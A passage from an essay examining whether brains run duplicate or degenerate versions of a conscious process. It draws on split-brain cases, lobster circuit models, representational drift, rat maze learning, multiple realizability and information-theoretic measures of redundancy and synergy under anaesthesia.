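| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

A patient who guessed would be right 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the version of the test. When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted she felt nothing. But she could use the same hand to locate every touch on its fingers, so she had not lost sensation there. Some process in her right hemisphere was using information that was unavailable for speech.

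Some of the other results are weaker because fatigue and frustration limited the number of trials. NR correctly named three of five objects in his left hand, where guessing would get about one right. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it narrowly misses statistical significance, but with so few trials, that is poor evidence that he was guessing. NR also copied all eight block patterns correctly with each hand. Either both hemispheres had this skill before the operation, or the exercises his family reported had taught it to one of them.

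These results count against the claim that split-brain patients control their whole body as a single agent. They don't directly show that TJ has two streams of experience, since her right hemisphere might locate touches without feeling them. But anyone who denies that the right hemisphere feels anything has to explain why similar behaviour counts as evidence of experience when the left hemisphere produces it.

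De Haan and colleagues report an argument that if TJ has two minds, both hemispheres must already have been conscious before surgery, and that this makes the two-minds hypothesis less plausible. The implication, if it held, would be what the argument from redundancy requires. Cutting fibres adds no new machinery, but that doesn't show that both minds were there already. One large lake can become two when the water level falls. Similarly, the operation may turn one process into two by removing the interactions that made it one.

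### A centimetre of connection

BT's results suggest that the two hemispheres need little connection to behave as one. The splenium mainly carries visual information, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he showed no sign of disconnection on any test. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a related brain-scan study by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, found that patients who kept some fibres in the splenium also kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, whereas a complete cut severely disrupted it.

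It isn't clear how much this depends on changes after the operation. The researchers first tested BT almost six years after his surgery, whereas some earlier patients who kept only the splenium had trouble with particular tasks when tested within months. BT's brain may have adapted to send other kinds of information through the remaining fibres, or he may have kept more fibres than they did. His case is evidence for one process that spans both hemispheres and can survive the loss of most of their connection, but it doesn't show that the spare capacity was available immediately after the operation.

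In the news report *New findings in split-brain science*, Fernandez (2025) reports that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The tests measured behaviour and coordinated brain activity, neither of which is quite the same as unified consciousness. Activity can be coordinated because both hemispheres receive the same signals from outside. Another project presented at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting therefore scanned eight patients at rest and while they watched a film, to find out how much shared input can make disconnected hemispheres seem connected. Shared input could also synchronise two copies of a process.

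Christof Koch used BT's case at the same symposium to support integrated information theory, which locates consciousness in whichever system has the most integrated causal power, a quantity called Φ. Koch argues that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres must at some point make Φ for the whole cortex fall below Φ for either hemisphere, and one mind then becomes two. On this account, BT has one mind, patients with a complete cut have two, and the second mind did not exist before the surgery.

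The German results are compatible with Koch's prediction, but they don't test it very specifically, because the behavioural tests didn't measure Φ and no one observed the supposed moment of division. According to de Haan and colleagues, global workspace theory also implies that independent conscious agents arise when parts of the brain can no longer communicate on a large scale.

None of these patients shows that an ordinary brain contains duplicates, but they create a serious difficulty for the exact-algorithm view. If the conscious algorithm is the one that two connected hemispheres run together, many of its steps can't take place after a complete cut, so the view implies that TJ isn't conscious at all. If it is instead the one that a disconnected hemisphere runs, the view implies that people with intact brains aren't conscious, because each of their hemispheres runs a different algorithm,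 with additional inputs from the other.

A defender could describe the algorithm coarsely enough that an intact brain, BT's brain and a single hemisphere can all run it. But if one hemisphere satisfies the description in a patient, each hemisphere of an ordinary brain may satisfy it too, and the ordinary brain would again contain extra subjects. The defender would probably reply that connected hemispheres don't count separately. They would then need to say how much connection is enough, and BT's case suggests that a centimetre or less may be.

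## Does the brain reach the same result by different processes?

Degeneracy is a harder problem for the exact-algorithm view than duplication is, because on that view at most one of two different processes can be the conscious algorithm. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. They argue that it is present at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter sequences specify the same building block of a protein.

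Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy requires different structures but not different steps. The doubling method has the same steps whether it is done with a pencil or on a chip. Two degenerate brain circuits might likewise run the same algorithm, and a theorist would then face only the problem of counting. The question of which algorithm is conscious comes up only if the steps differ too.

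It also matters where and when the different processes occur. If two animals of the same species use different processes, it becomes doubtful that all conscious members of the species run exactly the same algorithm, though neither brain has to run more than one. If a single brain changes its process over time, anyone who ties consciousness to a specific algorithm has to explain how the animal stays conscious. We have to choose which process is the conscious one only if they run in the same brain at the same time. The evidence for variation between animals and over time is much better than the evidence for different processes running at once in one brain.

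### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

Some of the best data on variation between animals come from a small cluster of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in three groups, one after another, in a cycle of about a second and a half. One group, the pacemaker, inhibits the other two, which fire as they recover, always in the same order.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to tune such a circuit. They built a computer model with one cell for each group and seven connections between the cells. They chose five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each connection, ranging from zero to strong enough to fix the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. This gave 150 sets of cells and 135,000 sets of connection strengths, and they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

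About four million circuits (20%) produced a three-part rhythm in the right order. The researchers then measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits for which all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits (2.2%), which included all 150 sets of cells. Six of the seven connections still covered the whole range of strengths. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

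Circuits with nearly identical rhythms also varied in their connection strengths. The researchers picked one circuit with a medium-paced rhythm and found 633 that came within 10% of it on every feature of the rhythm. Most of the connection strengths in this group still spanned the full range.

Some of the successful circuits have a connection strength of zero where others have a working connection, so it is hard to argue that they all run one algorithm with different numbers in it. On Chalmers's account, a program includes the way each component depends on the others, so these circuits run different programs at the grain of single cells. At a coarser grain, where the steps are just "the pacemaker fires, then the second group, then the third", they all run the same program.

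The model leaves out two types of neuron, and Prinz and colleagues call it only semi-realistic. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, question whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much, since a setting that would work may not be one that any lobster uses. But Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements from living animals, in which the density of a given electrical current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on degeneracy, recordings have confirmed that animals with structural differences produce the same rhythm. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, describe a process that could explain this, in which neurons adjust their ion channels and connections until they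 reach a target level of activity.

A real lobster also has to keep its stomach working when chemicals such as dopamine alter its neurons. Two circuits that match under ordinary conditions might respond differently to dopamine, in which case they would not compute the same function. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out many of their circuits. In later simulations that included dopamine, the models that still performed correctly differed widely in some settings.

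The circuit in a lobster's stomach matters here because it is small and its task is well defined, though nobody thinks it is conscious. If circuits of this size can vary so much, two human brains probably don't match connection by connection either. A defender of the exact-algorithm view would then have to describe the conscious algorithm more coarsely than at the level of individual connections, as the differences between parents and children already suggested.

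### A stable task with changing neurons

A single brain also changes while the animal does the same task every day. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed individual neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where they had to turn left if the walls at the start were white and right if they were black. They had already mastered the task, and their performance stayed mostly stable.

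On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons were informative, meaning that the researchers could predict the type of trial better than chance from that neuron's activity alone. But only about 2% of neurons were informative on every day that the researchers could identify them. Fewer than 5% switched from favouring one type of trial to favouring the other. More often, a neuron stopped carrying the information and another started. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift. Even so, a fixed method of predicting the type of trial from the whole population's activity still worked better than chance for over a week.

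The mice needed this part of the brain for the task. When the researchers used light to suppress it in a separate group, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. The suppression may also have affected other areas. But not every mouse depends on the area to the same degree. Other experiments found that mice with different training histories use different cortical areas to solve the same navigation task.

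Drift is also coordinated across much of the cortex. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four regions while six mice walked round a figure-of-eight maze in sessions spread over 47 days. The patterns of activity at each place in the maze had an average correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions, but only 0.12 between the most distant ones. All four regions drifted at a similar pace, and when one departed from its usual pace, the others tended to as well.

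The researchers found that the drift was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection that keeps all distances and angles the same. Suppose we plot each place in the maze as a point whose coordinates are the activity levels of two neurons. If we rotate the plot about its centre, the points get new coordinates, so both neurons now respond differently at each place, but the distances between the points stay the same. The relations between the brain's responses to different places can therefore stay the same even though individual neurons have changed their roles.

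*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a network can drift without any change in what it computes. It analyses networks whose units only add up weighted inputs, where many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, the first stage of a two-stage chain might double a number and the second triple it. The stages can gradually swap roles, as long as each change in one makes up for the change in the other. An input of 5 gives 30 throughout, but the number passed between the stages goes from 10 to 15. Anything that reads this middle number would have to adjust, and the paper reports that a decoder fitted to a network's initial activity soon performs badly as the network drifts.

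Strictly speaking, doubling a number and then tripling it is a different sequence of steps from tripling it and then doubling it. If the conscious algorithm contained steps like these, and drift changed them, the exact-algorithm view would imply that a person is conscious for a few weeks at most and then goes on talking and working without any experience. That implication is a good reason not to define the algorithm by what particular neurons do.

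A defender could instead define the algorithm by the relations between states of the whole population. Drift would then change only the mapping from neurons to those states, and the algorithm would stay the same. This fits the results from Peters and colleagues well, but it may not meet Chalmers's requirement that each component of the algorithm have its own region of the physical system, because every component would be spread across the same neurons. Mallah's exceptions for components that depend on different aspects of the same parts might help.

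Drift gives no reason to think that a brain contains several subjects. The old pattern disappears as the new one develops, so the two are never complete at the same time.

It is also unclear how much of the measured drift comes from the brain itself. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) asked 14 adults to look freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more a participant's gaze differed between them. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each picture that a participant had looked at less and fed the dimmed pictures into an artificial neural network with fixed connections. The network's activity also drifted. They didn't record from anyone's brain, so the experiment shows that changes in gaze could produce apparent drift, but not how much of the drift measured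 in brains they account for. Peters and colleagues found that drift persisted when they corrected for their mice's position, speed, acceleration and force on the apparatus, but none of these measures gaze.

Some neurons hardly drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reviews reports of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans, but it also describes neurons that stayed stable. Neurons in bats responded very consistently along fixed flight routes, and neurons in monkeys kept their preferences for faces for months. In one brain area of songbirds, drift was minimal when the birds performed their song and greater when they practised. There are several theories of what causes drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes proposals that attribute it to noisy learning or to the constant storage of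 new memories, while *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that doesn't require the connections between neurons to change.

### Two ways through a maze

A 1996 experiment by Mark Packard and James McGaugh comes closer to showing two different processes available for one task at the same time, which neither the lobsters nor the drifting mice had. They trained rats in a cross-shaped maze, always starting them from the same arm and putting food in the same side arm. During training, a rat could reach the food either by learning where in the room it was or by learning which way to turn at the junction.

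On days 8 and 16, the researchers tested which method each rat was using by starting it from the opposite arm. A rat relying on the place would still go to the usual arm, while a rat relying on the turn would turn the same way as before and end up in the wrong arm. Before each test, the researchers injected either harmless salt water or a local anaesthetic into one of two brain areas, the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus.

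| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Most rats went to the place | Most rats made the usual turn |
| Anaesthetic in the hippocampus | No clear preference | Most rats made the usual turn |
| Anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus | Most rats went to the place | Most rats went to the place |

The most important result comes from the rats that received anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus on day 16. Habit would normally have controlled their behaviour by then, but these rats went to the place instead. They had no time to learn the place again, so their memory of it must have remained usable while habit controlled their behaviour.

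This is strong evidence that one brain can contain two different ways of solving a problem, but weaker evidence that both were running at once. On an ordinary trial on day 16, the place system may have been computing a route that had no effect on the rat's movements, or it may have been idle until the anaesthetic inactivated the caudate nucleus. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers gave the anaesthetic before the trial started.

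The two methods also don't quite compute the same function, because a function covers every possible input and they agree only on the inputs that the rats met in training. From the opposite arm they lead to different places, which is how the experimenters could tell them apart. Such partial agreement is probably common in brains, since there is no pressure from evolution or learning for two processes to agree in situations that never arise.

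Suppose the place method were the conscious algorithm and the habit were not. If the place system went idle as the habit took over, the rat's experience would fade with practice. A defender of the exact-algorithm view might welcome this, because people often remember little of a drive along a familiar road. They could say that a brain can produce the same behaviour in several ways, only one of them conscious. But a person who drives home out of habit is usually still conscious of something, such as a conversation or a song on the radio. The comparison suggests that some skills don't need consciousness, not that all of a person's consciousness comes and goes with the method they use.

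### Human abilities that survive damage

People also seem to have several ways of doing many tasks. A skilled reader can sound out "cat" letter by letter or recognise it as a whole word. These methods also overlap only partly, because sounding out fails with "yacht" and whole-word recognition fails with an invented word.

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why the usual brain research methods can miss alternative systems for the same task. Suppose two systems can each do a task alone, and both are active in healthy people. A brain scan will show activity in both, just as it would if the task needed both. A patient who has lost one system may perform normally, which makes the lost system look irrelevant.

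They therefore recommend alternating between brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage. Researchers could scan healthy people to find which areas are active during a task, then test patients with damage to one of those areas. If the patients can still do the task, researchers can scan them to see which areas they are using, then look for patients who have damage to those areas as well. Patients should fail the task only when the damage affects every system that would be enough on its own. The number of such systems is called the order of degeneracy.

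If several brain systems are each sufficient for a task, there may be no single area that is both necessary and sufficient for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes an earlier hope that studies of brain damage would identify the necessary areas and brain scans would identify the sufficient ones.

Evidence from patients is suggestive but hard to interpret. Price and Crinion (2005) reviewed brain scans of people with aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke. How they recovered depended on the task, the site of the damage and the time since the stroke. Price and Crinion called for larger studies and a better understanding of how healthy people differ in the pathways they use for language. These differences matter for the argument from redundancy because if half of a group use one pathway and half use another, the average scan will show both, even though no one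 in the group has two processes running at once.

Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, modelled how a person might recover the ability to repeat words. Their model had a default system and a less-used alternative. In one simulation, they disconnected the default system completely and left the alternative intact. They note that a damaged system may respond rapidly, after learning, or in both ways. The model shows how an existing alternative could take over, but it isn't evidence that patients have one. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* uses a similar model and describes matching the model's parts to brain areas as a way to generate hypotheses.

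A defender of the exact-algorithm view could accept clear evidence of two pathways for word repetition. A patient who repeats words through a different pathway is presumably still conscious of them, but the pathway might only supply words to the conscious algorithm without being part of it. To challenge the view directly, researchers would have to find degeneracy in whatever process makes the person conscious, and they can't look for it until someone specifies that process.

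### One function or several

Philosophers have argued about similar evidence for decades under the name "multiple realizability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines this as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind, such as pain. The thesis was a central argument against the identity theory, which says that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Critics have increasingly questioned whether brains provide any real examples of multiple realizability.

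Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that the brain does reach the same result by different processes. Figdor points out that neuroscientists have developed a biological concept of multiple realization as an alternative to matching each function with a single structure. If different sets of brain areas can each support the same cognitive task, as Price and Friston believe, then the function has more than one realization within a single species. *Multiple Realizability, Identity Theory, and the Gradual Reorganization Principle* draws a similar conclusion from people with extensive brain damage that developed slowly, but no measurable psychological deficits.

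The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a higher standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), where they count two things as different realizations of a function only if they perform it in relevantly different ways. A corkscrew with two levers and one pulled by hand might qualify, but a red corkscrew and a blue one don't, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. The difference must also exceed the ordinary variation between members of the same kind. By this standard, many of Prinz and colleagues' circuits might be only individual variants of one mechanism. The two maze-learning systems clearly work in different ways, but a critic can argue that place memory and habit are two separate functions rather than two realizations of one.

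William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realization often seems obvious only because philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brain states. "Finding the food" is one function if we ignore how the rat does it, but two if we describe the rat's psychology in as much detail as its brain.

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, deny that the brain's ability to reorganise itself supports that hypothesis. They examine several cases and argue that the reorganisation stems from mechanisms and processes the brain already had, though these need not include a second copy of the lost process. If the new tissue works in the same way as the old, the same algorithm is running in a new location, and the patient's recovery is no evidence of a different one.

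The critics therefore offer some help to a defender of the exact-algorithm view, who would like apparent alternatives to turn out to be the same process. The defender can accept this help and still hold that a silicon chip could be conscious, because that depends on what could run the algorithm, not on how much human brains vary. If the critics show that the alternatives are variants of one mechanism, the defender can say that they run the same algorithm, but only by describing it coarsely. If the critics instead show that the alternatives are separate functions, they run different algorithms, and the defender still has to say which of them, if any, is conscious.

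There is now considerable evidence of neural reuse, meaning that the brain uses the same area for many different tasks. Some defenders of the older view that separate abilities have their own dedicated modules point to patients who lose one ability and keep the rest. They argue that if abilities shared so many parts, damage to one part should affect several abilities. In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli takes this evidence seriously but argues that redundancy explains it better than dedicated modules do.

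The brain could have several copies of a component that many abilities need. If reading uses one copy and recognising faces uses another, a small injury could destroy the first copy and leave face recognition untouched. The brain would then contain a lot of redundancy, but the duplicates would be components divided among different processes. Losing an ability after a small injury would be evidence against a complete backup for that ability, since a running backup should have preserved it.

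## What do measures of shared information show?

In much of neuroscience, "redundancy" means informational redundancy, which is easy to mistake for algorithmic redundancy. Two brain areas may both carry the result of a computation that only one of them performed. In the lopsided mice, for example, the right hemisphere represented a choice that it could not maintain alone.

Two processes can also run the same algorithm without sharing any information. Suppose two clerks both multiply by doubling, but for customers who pick their numbers independently. Nobody could then learn anything about one clerk's answer from the other's.

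Several recent studies measure shared information in living human brains and compare conscious brains with unconscious ones. If a brain ran several copies of its conscious algorithm on the same input, the copies should share a lot of information, so these studies might seem to test the argument from redundancy.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss involves 1 bit of uncertainty, so a reliable report of the toss carries 1 bit of information about it. If there are two reports, their information may overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to deal with such cases. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

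total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic.

Information from two sources is redundant if either source alone provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues use a person's two eyes as an example in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024). Whatever the person can still see after closing one eye is redundant, and whatever only the closed eye could see is unique to it. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic because neither eye provides it alone.

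If the target is a single coin toss and two sources each copy the result, the second source adds nothing to the first. Now suppose someone tosses two coins, each source reports one of them, and the target is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads. Either report alone leaves the target at fifty-fifty, but the two together determine it.

| Case | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both together | Redundant | Synergistic |
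|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the creature's modules | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

(All amounts are in bits, and none of the three cases involves unique information.)

The last row applies the method to the imaginary creature with three modules in its head. The target is the right answer, each module gives it 90% of the time, and yes and no are right equally often. To divide the total of 0.74 bits, we need a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer take each possible outcome *s* of the target, find the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, and average over the outcomes:

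redundancy = Σ *p*(*s*) × min[*I*(*s*; source 1), *I*(*s*; source 2)].

Each module gives 0.53 bits about either outcome, so the redundancy is 0.53 bits and the remaining 0.21 bits are synergistic. The synergy arises because agreement is better evidence than a single answer. When the modules agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. Yet they run the same algorithm side by side and never affect each other, so two sources can have synergy even when they are duplicates.

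Many studies report only one number, redundancy minus synergy. Williams and Beer object that this difference confounds the two, since a system with plenty of both can score the same as a system with neither.

Their own definition is also open to dispute. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that it doesn't fully capture redundancy. Suppose the target is the results of two independent coin tosses, and each source reports one of them. The sources seem to have nothing in common, but the formula yields 1 bit of redundancy because each source gives 1 bit about every possible outcome. The formula compares only the amounts of information, and two sources can give equal amounts without giving the same information.

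Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. According to *Shannon invariants* (2025), it isn't always clear which is best for a given analysis, and a full decomposition is impractical for more than a handful of variables. The decomposition has four parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Studies of the whole brain therefore often examine regions two at a time.

An older approach deals more directly with parts that do the same job. In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) distinguished degeneracy from redundancy, a term they reserved for identical elements that perform the same function. They measured both using the average mutual information between subsets of a network's elements and a sheet of output elements. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolution, reports that complexity rose considerably whenever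 Tononi and colleagues increased degeneracy in their model networks. Complexity was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together. The link between degeneracy and complexity is some reason to expect degeneracy in a complex brain. But a measure of how strongly parts are related to an output doesn't reveal the steps between them, so it can't show whether two degenerate parts run different algorithms.

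### Repeated signals in the eye and the fly's brain

Ganglion cells carry visual signals from the eye to the brain. In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (2005), Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues placed salamander retinas on a grid of electrodes and recorded from many of these cells at once while projecting natural film clips onto them. For each pair of cells, they added up the information each carried about the film and subtracted the information the two carried together. They divided the difference by the smaller of the two individual amounts. A pair scores 0 if the cells carry independent information and 1 if one cell adds nothing to what the other carries.

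Among 1,838 pairs of retinal cells, the highest scores were about 0.5, and most pairs were nearly independent even when the cells were close together. But a typical cell shared some information with about 114 others, with an overlap of roughly 10% each. Adding up these overlaps, the researchers estimated that the retina represents visual information about ten times over.

A moderate score on this measure doesn't rule out duplicates. Two of the creature's modules would score about 0.6 even though they are exact duplicates, because each makes its own mistakes, which limits how much information they share. Puchalla and colleagues found a similar limit in real cells. When the whole screen flickered uniformly, giving every cell the same stimulation, no pair scored above 0.8.

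The overlap is also compatible with a single process that feeds many cells. To find out where it came from, the researchers replaced the films with a checkerboard whose squares flickered at random. Neighbouring squares were almost uncorrelated, but the retina still represented the information about ten times over. The researchers attributed most of the repetition to circuitry that makes nearby cells sensitive to the same features. If cells receive signals from the same circuitry, counting the cells that carry a piece of information overstates how many times the retina has computed it.

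Puchalla and colleagues suggest that the repetition could protect against misfiring cells or give important information more influence on the brain, though they allow that it may have no use. *Clustering of Neural Activity* also connects the repetition with error correction. An important limitation of the estimates is that they average over all patterns of activity, and cells that are redundant on average may still produce particular patterns that are synergistic. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) therefore looked at the retina's code in more detail in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*.

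Work on fruit flies shows that the role of a redundant signal can depend on where it goes. According to Harvard Medical School, Hokto Kazama and Rachel Wilson recorded from pairs of neurons in the fly's smell system. Many pairs carried highly redundant signals, which went to two higher brain regions. In one region, the signals converged on neurons that may use them to check for errors, because a faint signal that arrives on several inputs is more likely to come from a real smell than from electrical noise. In the other, the signals spread out to separate destinations.

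Signals that converge contribute to one result, like the inputs to the creature's voter, while signals that spread out could supply several different processes. Two neurons share the same amount of information in both cases, so that amount doesn't tell us how many processes use the information.

### Maps of the human brain

Studies of people usually rely on functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In 2022, Andrea Luppi and others used it to map redundancy and synergy across the resting brain. They treated the past activity of two regions as the sources and their future activity as the target. Redundancy is high if each region's past predicts the same things about the future, and synergy is high if the two pasts together predict more than either does alone.

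*Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications* summarises the results of a study that examined every pair among 232 brain regions. Redundancy was especially prominent in the primary sensory and motor areas and the insula. Synergy was relatively more important in the default-mode network and the fronto-parietal network, which helps control demanding tasks. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* suggests that these higher regions need synergy because they combine information from elsewhere and reuse it in new settings.

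To make this map, the researchers ranked every region once for synergy and once for redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. Luppi and colleagues, who used the same method in 2024, warn that a region on the synergistic side may still have more redundancy than synergy. The map therefore doesn't show that the brain keeps many duplicates in sensory areas and few in the areas that support thought.

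Their formula can also give a positive value for synergy between two regions that have no contact. It takes what the two regions' pasts together predict about their joint future and subtracts what the better single predictor provides. Suppose the regions have no contact and each predicts 1 bit of its own future. Together they predict 2 bits and either alone predicts 1, so the formula gives 1 bit of synergy. A region's place on the map may therefore partly reflect how steady its own activity is.

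Other methods produce different maps. *Interaction Information Along Lifespan of the Resting Brain Dynamics* examined how a third region changes the information that two others share, and found high redundancy in the default-mode network, where Luppi's map has synergy. The most synergistic areas were mainly deep structures such as the amygdala and hippocampus. This disagreement is a serious problem for using such maps to locate duplicates.

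The size of the group matters too, because a brain can be mostly redundant as a whole and still contain many synergistic parts. The O-information of a system is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms* (Rebbin, Down and colleagues, 2025), three copies of one random bit score +1 bit, and three bits linked by XOR score −1 bit. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* reports strongly positive scores for the whole cortex, divided into 200 regions, even after the signal that all regions share was removed: 79.16 nats in one dataset and 46.69 in another (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The researchers suspected that this overall redundancy hid smaller synergistic groups, and they found many.

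The balance between synergy and redundancy also changes over time. In *Time-varying synergy/redundancy dominance in the human cerebral cortex*, Pope, Varley and colleagues (2025) tracked it from moment to moment in 95 resting people and found that it varied in highly structured ways. If each redundant region were a separate copy of the conscious process, the number of conscious subjects in a brain might rise and fall while the person rested.

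*Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* describes more direct recordings, taken with electrodes from five marmosets as they listened to sequences with unexpected sounds. The signals were synergistic even in the early stages of the auditory cortex, although maps from brain scans rank sensory areas high for redundancy. The tasks and species differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the marmoset recordings are a reason not to assume that sensory cortex just holds copies of the same information.

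### Anaesthesia and brain injury

Integrated information theory and global workspace theory both hold that consciousness involves bringing information together. Luppi and colleagues therefore expected integration between regions to fall when people lose consciousness. They analysed scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and of 22 patients with disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. They calculated a form of integrated information for each pair among 454 regions.

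An earlier version of this measure takes what two regions together predict about their future and subtracts what each predicts about its own future. This subtracts any redundant information twice, so the result can be negative. The revised version adds the redundancy back once. The table applies both versions to three imaginary pairs of regions, each of which holds one random bit.

| What the regions do | Predicted together | Sum predicted alone | Earlier measure | Revised measure |
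|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match, and keep their bit | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hold unrelated bits, and keep them | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold unrelated bits, and swap them | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Perfect copies therefore have no integrated information between them on the revised measure, and neither do unconnected regions. The regions that only swap bits still score highest, because the revised measure counts the transfer of information as well as synergy.

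With this measure, Luppi and colleagues found connections that weakened in both the anaesthetised volunteers and the patients, and recovered when the volunteers woke. Almost all of these connections were in the default-mode network, and they linked regions that the researchers call gateways, which have synergistic interactions with many other networks. They distinguish gateways from broadcasters, which have redundant interactions with many networks because they send out copies of the same information. Connections between broadcasters did not reliably weaken. Some connections grew stronger, including in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but these increases varied with the method of analysis.

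These results don't establish that loss of consciousness tracks synergy more than redundancy, because the study didn't test changes in redundancy separately. In the same study, the earlier measure revealed no reductions common to anaesthesia and brain injury. Since the two measures differ only by the redundancy term, redundancy may also have fallen in the same connections. Luppi and colleagues also cite an electrode study in monkeys that found a shift away from synergy under anaesthesia, but it measured the balance between synergy and redundancy, which can shift when either one changes.

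The comparison of conscious with unconscious people is also imperfect. Some of the patients were in a minimally conscious state, in which people show signs of awareness. Some of the anaesthetised volunteers may have been dreaming, since earlier research found dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia. Because everyone was scanned at rest, when the default-mode network is especially active, the study may exaggerate that network's importance.

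A larger study has since extended the main result to other mammals. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, compared wakefulness with anaesthesia in 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, using several drugs. Average integrated information fell under anaesthesia in every species, except with one combination of drugs in mice. It rose again when the people recovered, and when the researchers woke macaques by stimulating the central thalamus, deep in the brain, while still giving them the anaesthetic.

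The macaque result makes it less likely that the change was just a side effect of the drugs. But the experiments measured responsiveness, which usually accompanies consciousness, though people can be conscious while unresponsive, as when they dream. The 2026 study also used the revised measure, so it doesn't test redundancy separately.

### Duplicates that contain synergy

If better studies confirmed that synergy disappears when consciousness is lost but redundancy does not, someone might argue that consciousness depends on combining different pieces of information. By this argument, an ordinary brain is unlikely to contain duplicates of the conscious process, because copies don't combine different pieces of information.

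The argument rests on a confusion between synergy within a process and redundancy between processes. Suppose two XOR circuits receive the same two coin tosses. Within each circuit, the two inputs are synergistic, because the output can't be predicted from either one alone. The outputs of the two circuits always match, so they are completely redundant. A drug that disabled both circuits would abolish the synergy in each. The drug would also abolish the synergy in a brain with only one circuit, so we can't infer the number of circuits from the loss of synergy.

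The findings provide some evidence about where duplicates could be. If consciousness depends on interactions between the front and back of the brain, a complete run of the conscious algorithm probably involves both and is unlikely to fit in a single small region. But two runs could use overlapping groups of neurons in the same regions. Each hemisphere could also have its own run, since the precuneus, medial prefrontal cortex and inferior parietal cortex, which lost integrated information, lie on both sides of the brain.

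Functional MRI is too coarse to settle this. Luppi and colleagues divided the cortex into 400 regions, or about 50 million neurons per region by Pakkenberg and Gundersen's counts. Two copies within a region would contribute to a single averaged signal. The scanner took one image every two seconds, and the researchers kept only fluctuations that take about 11 seconds or longer per cycle. If a step of the conscious algorithm takes a fraction of a second, the scans can't capture it.

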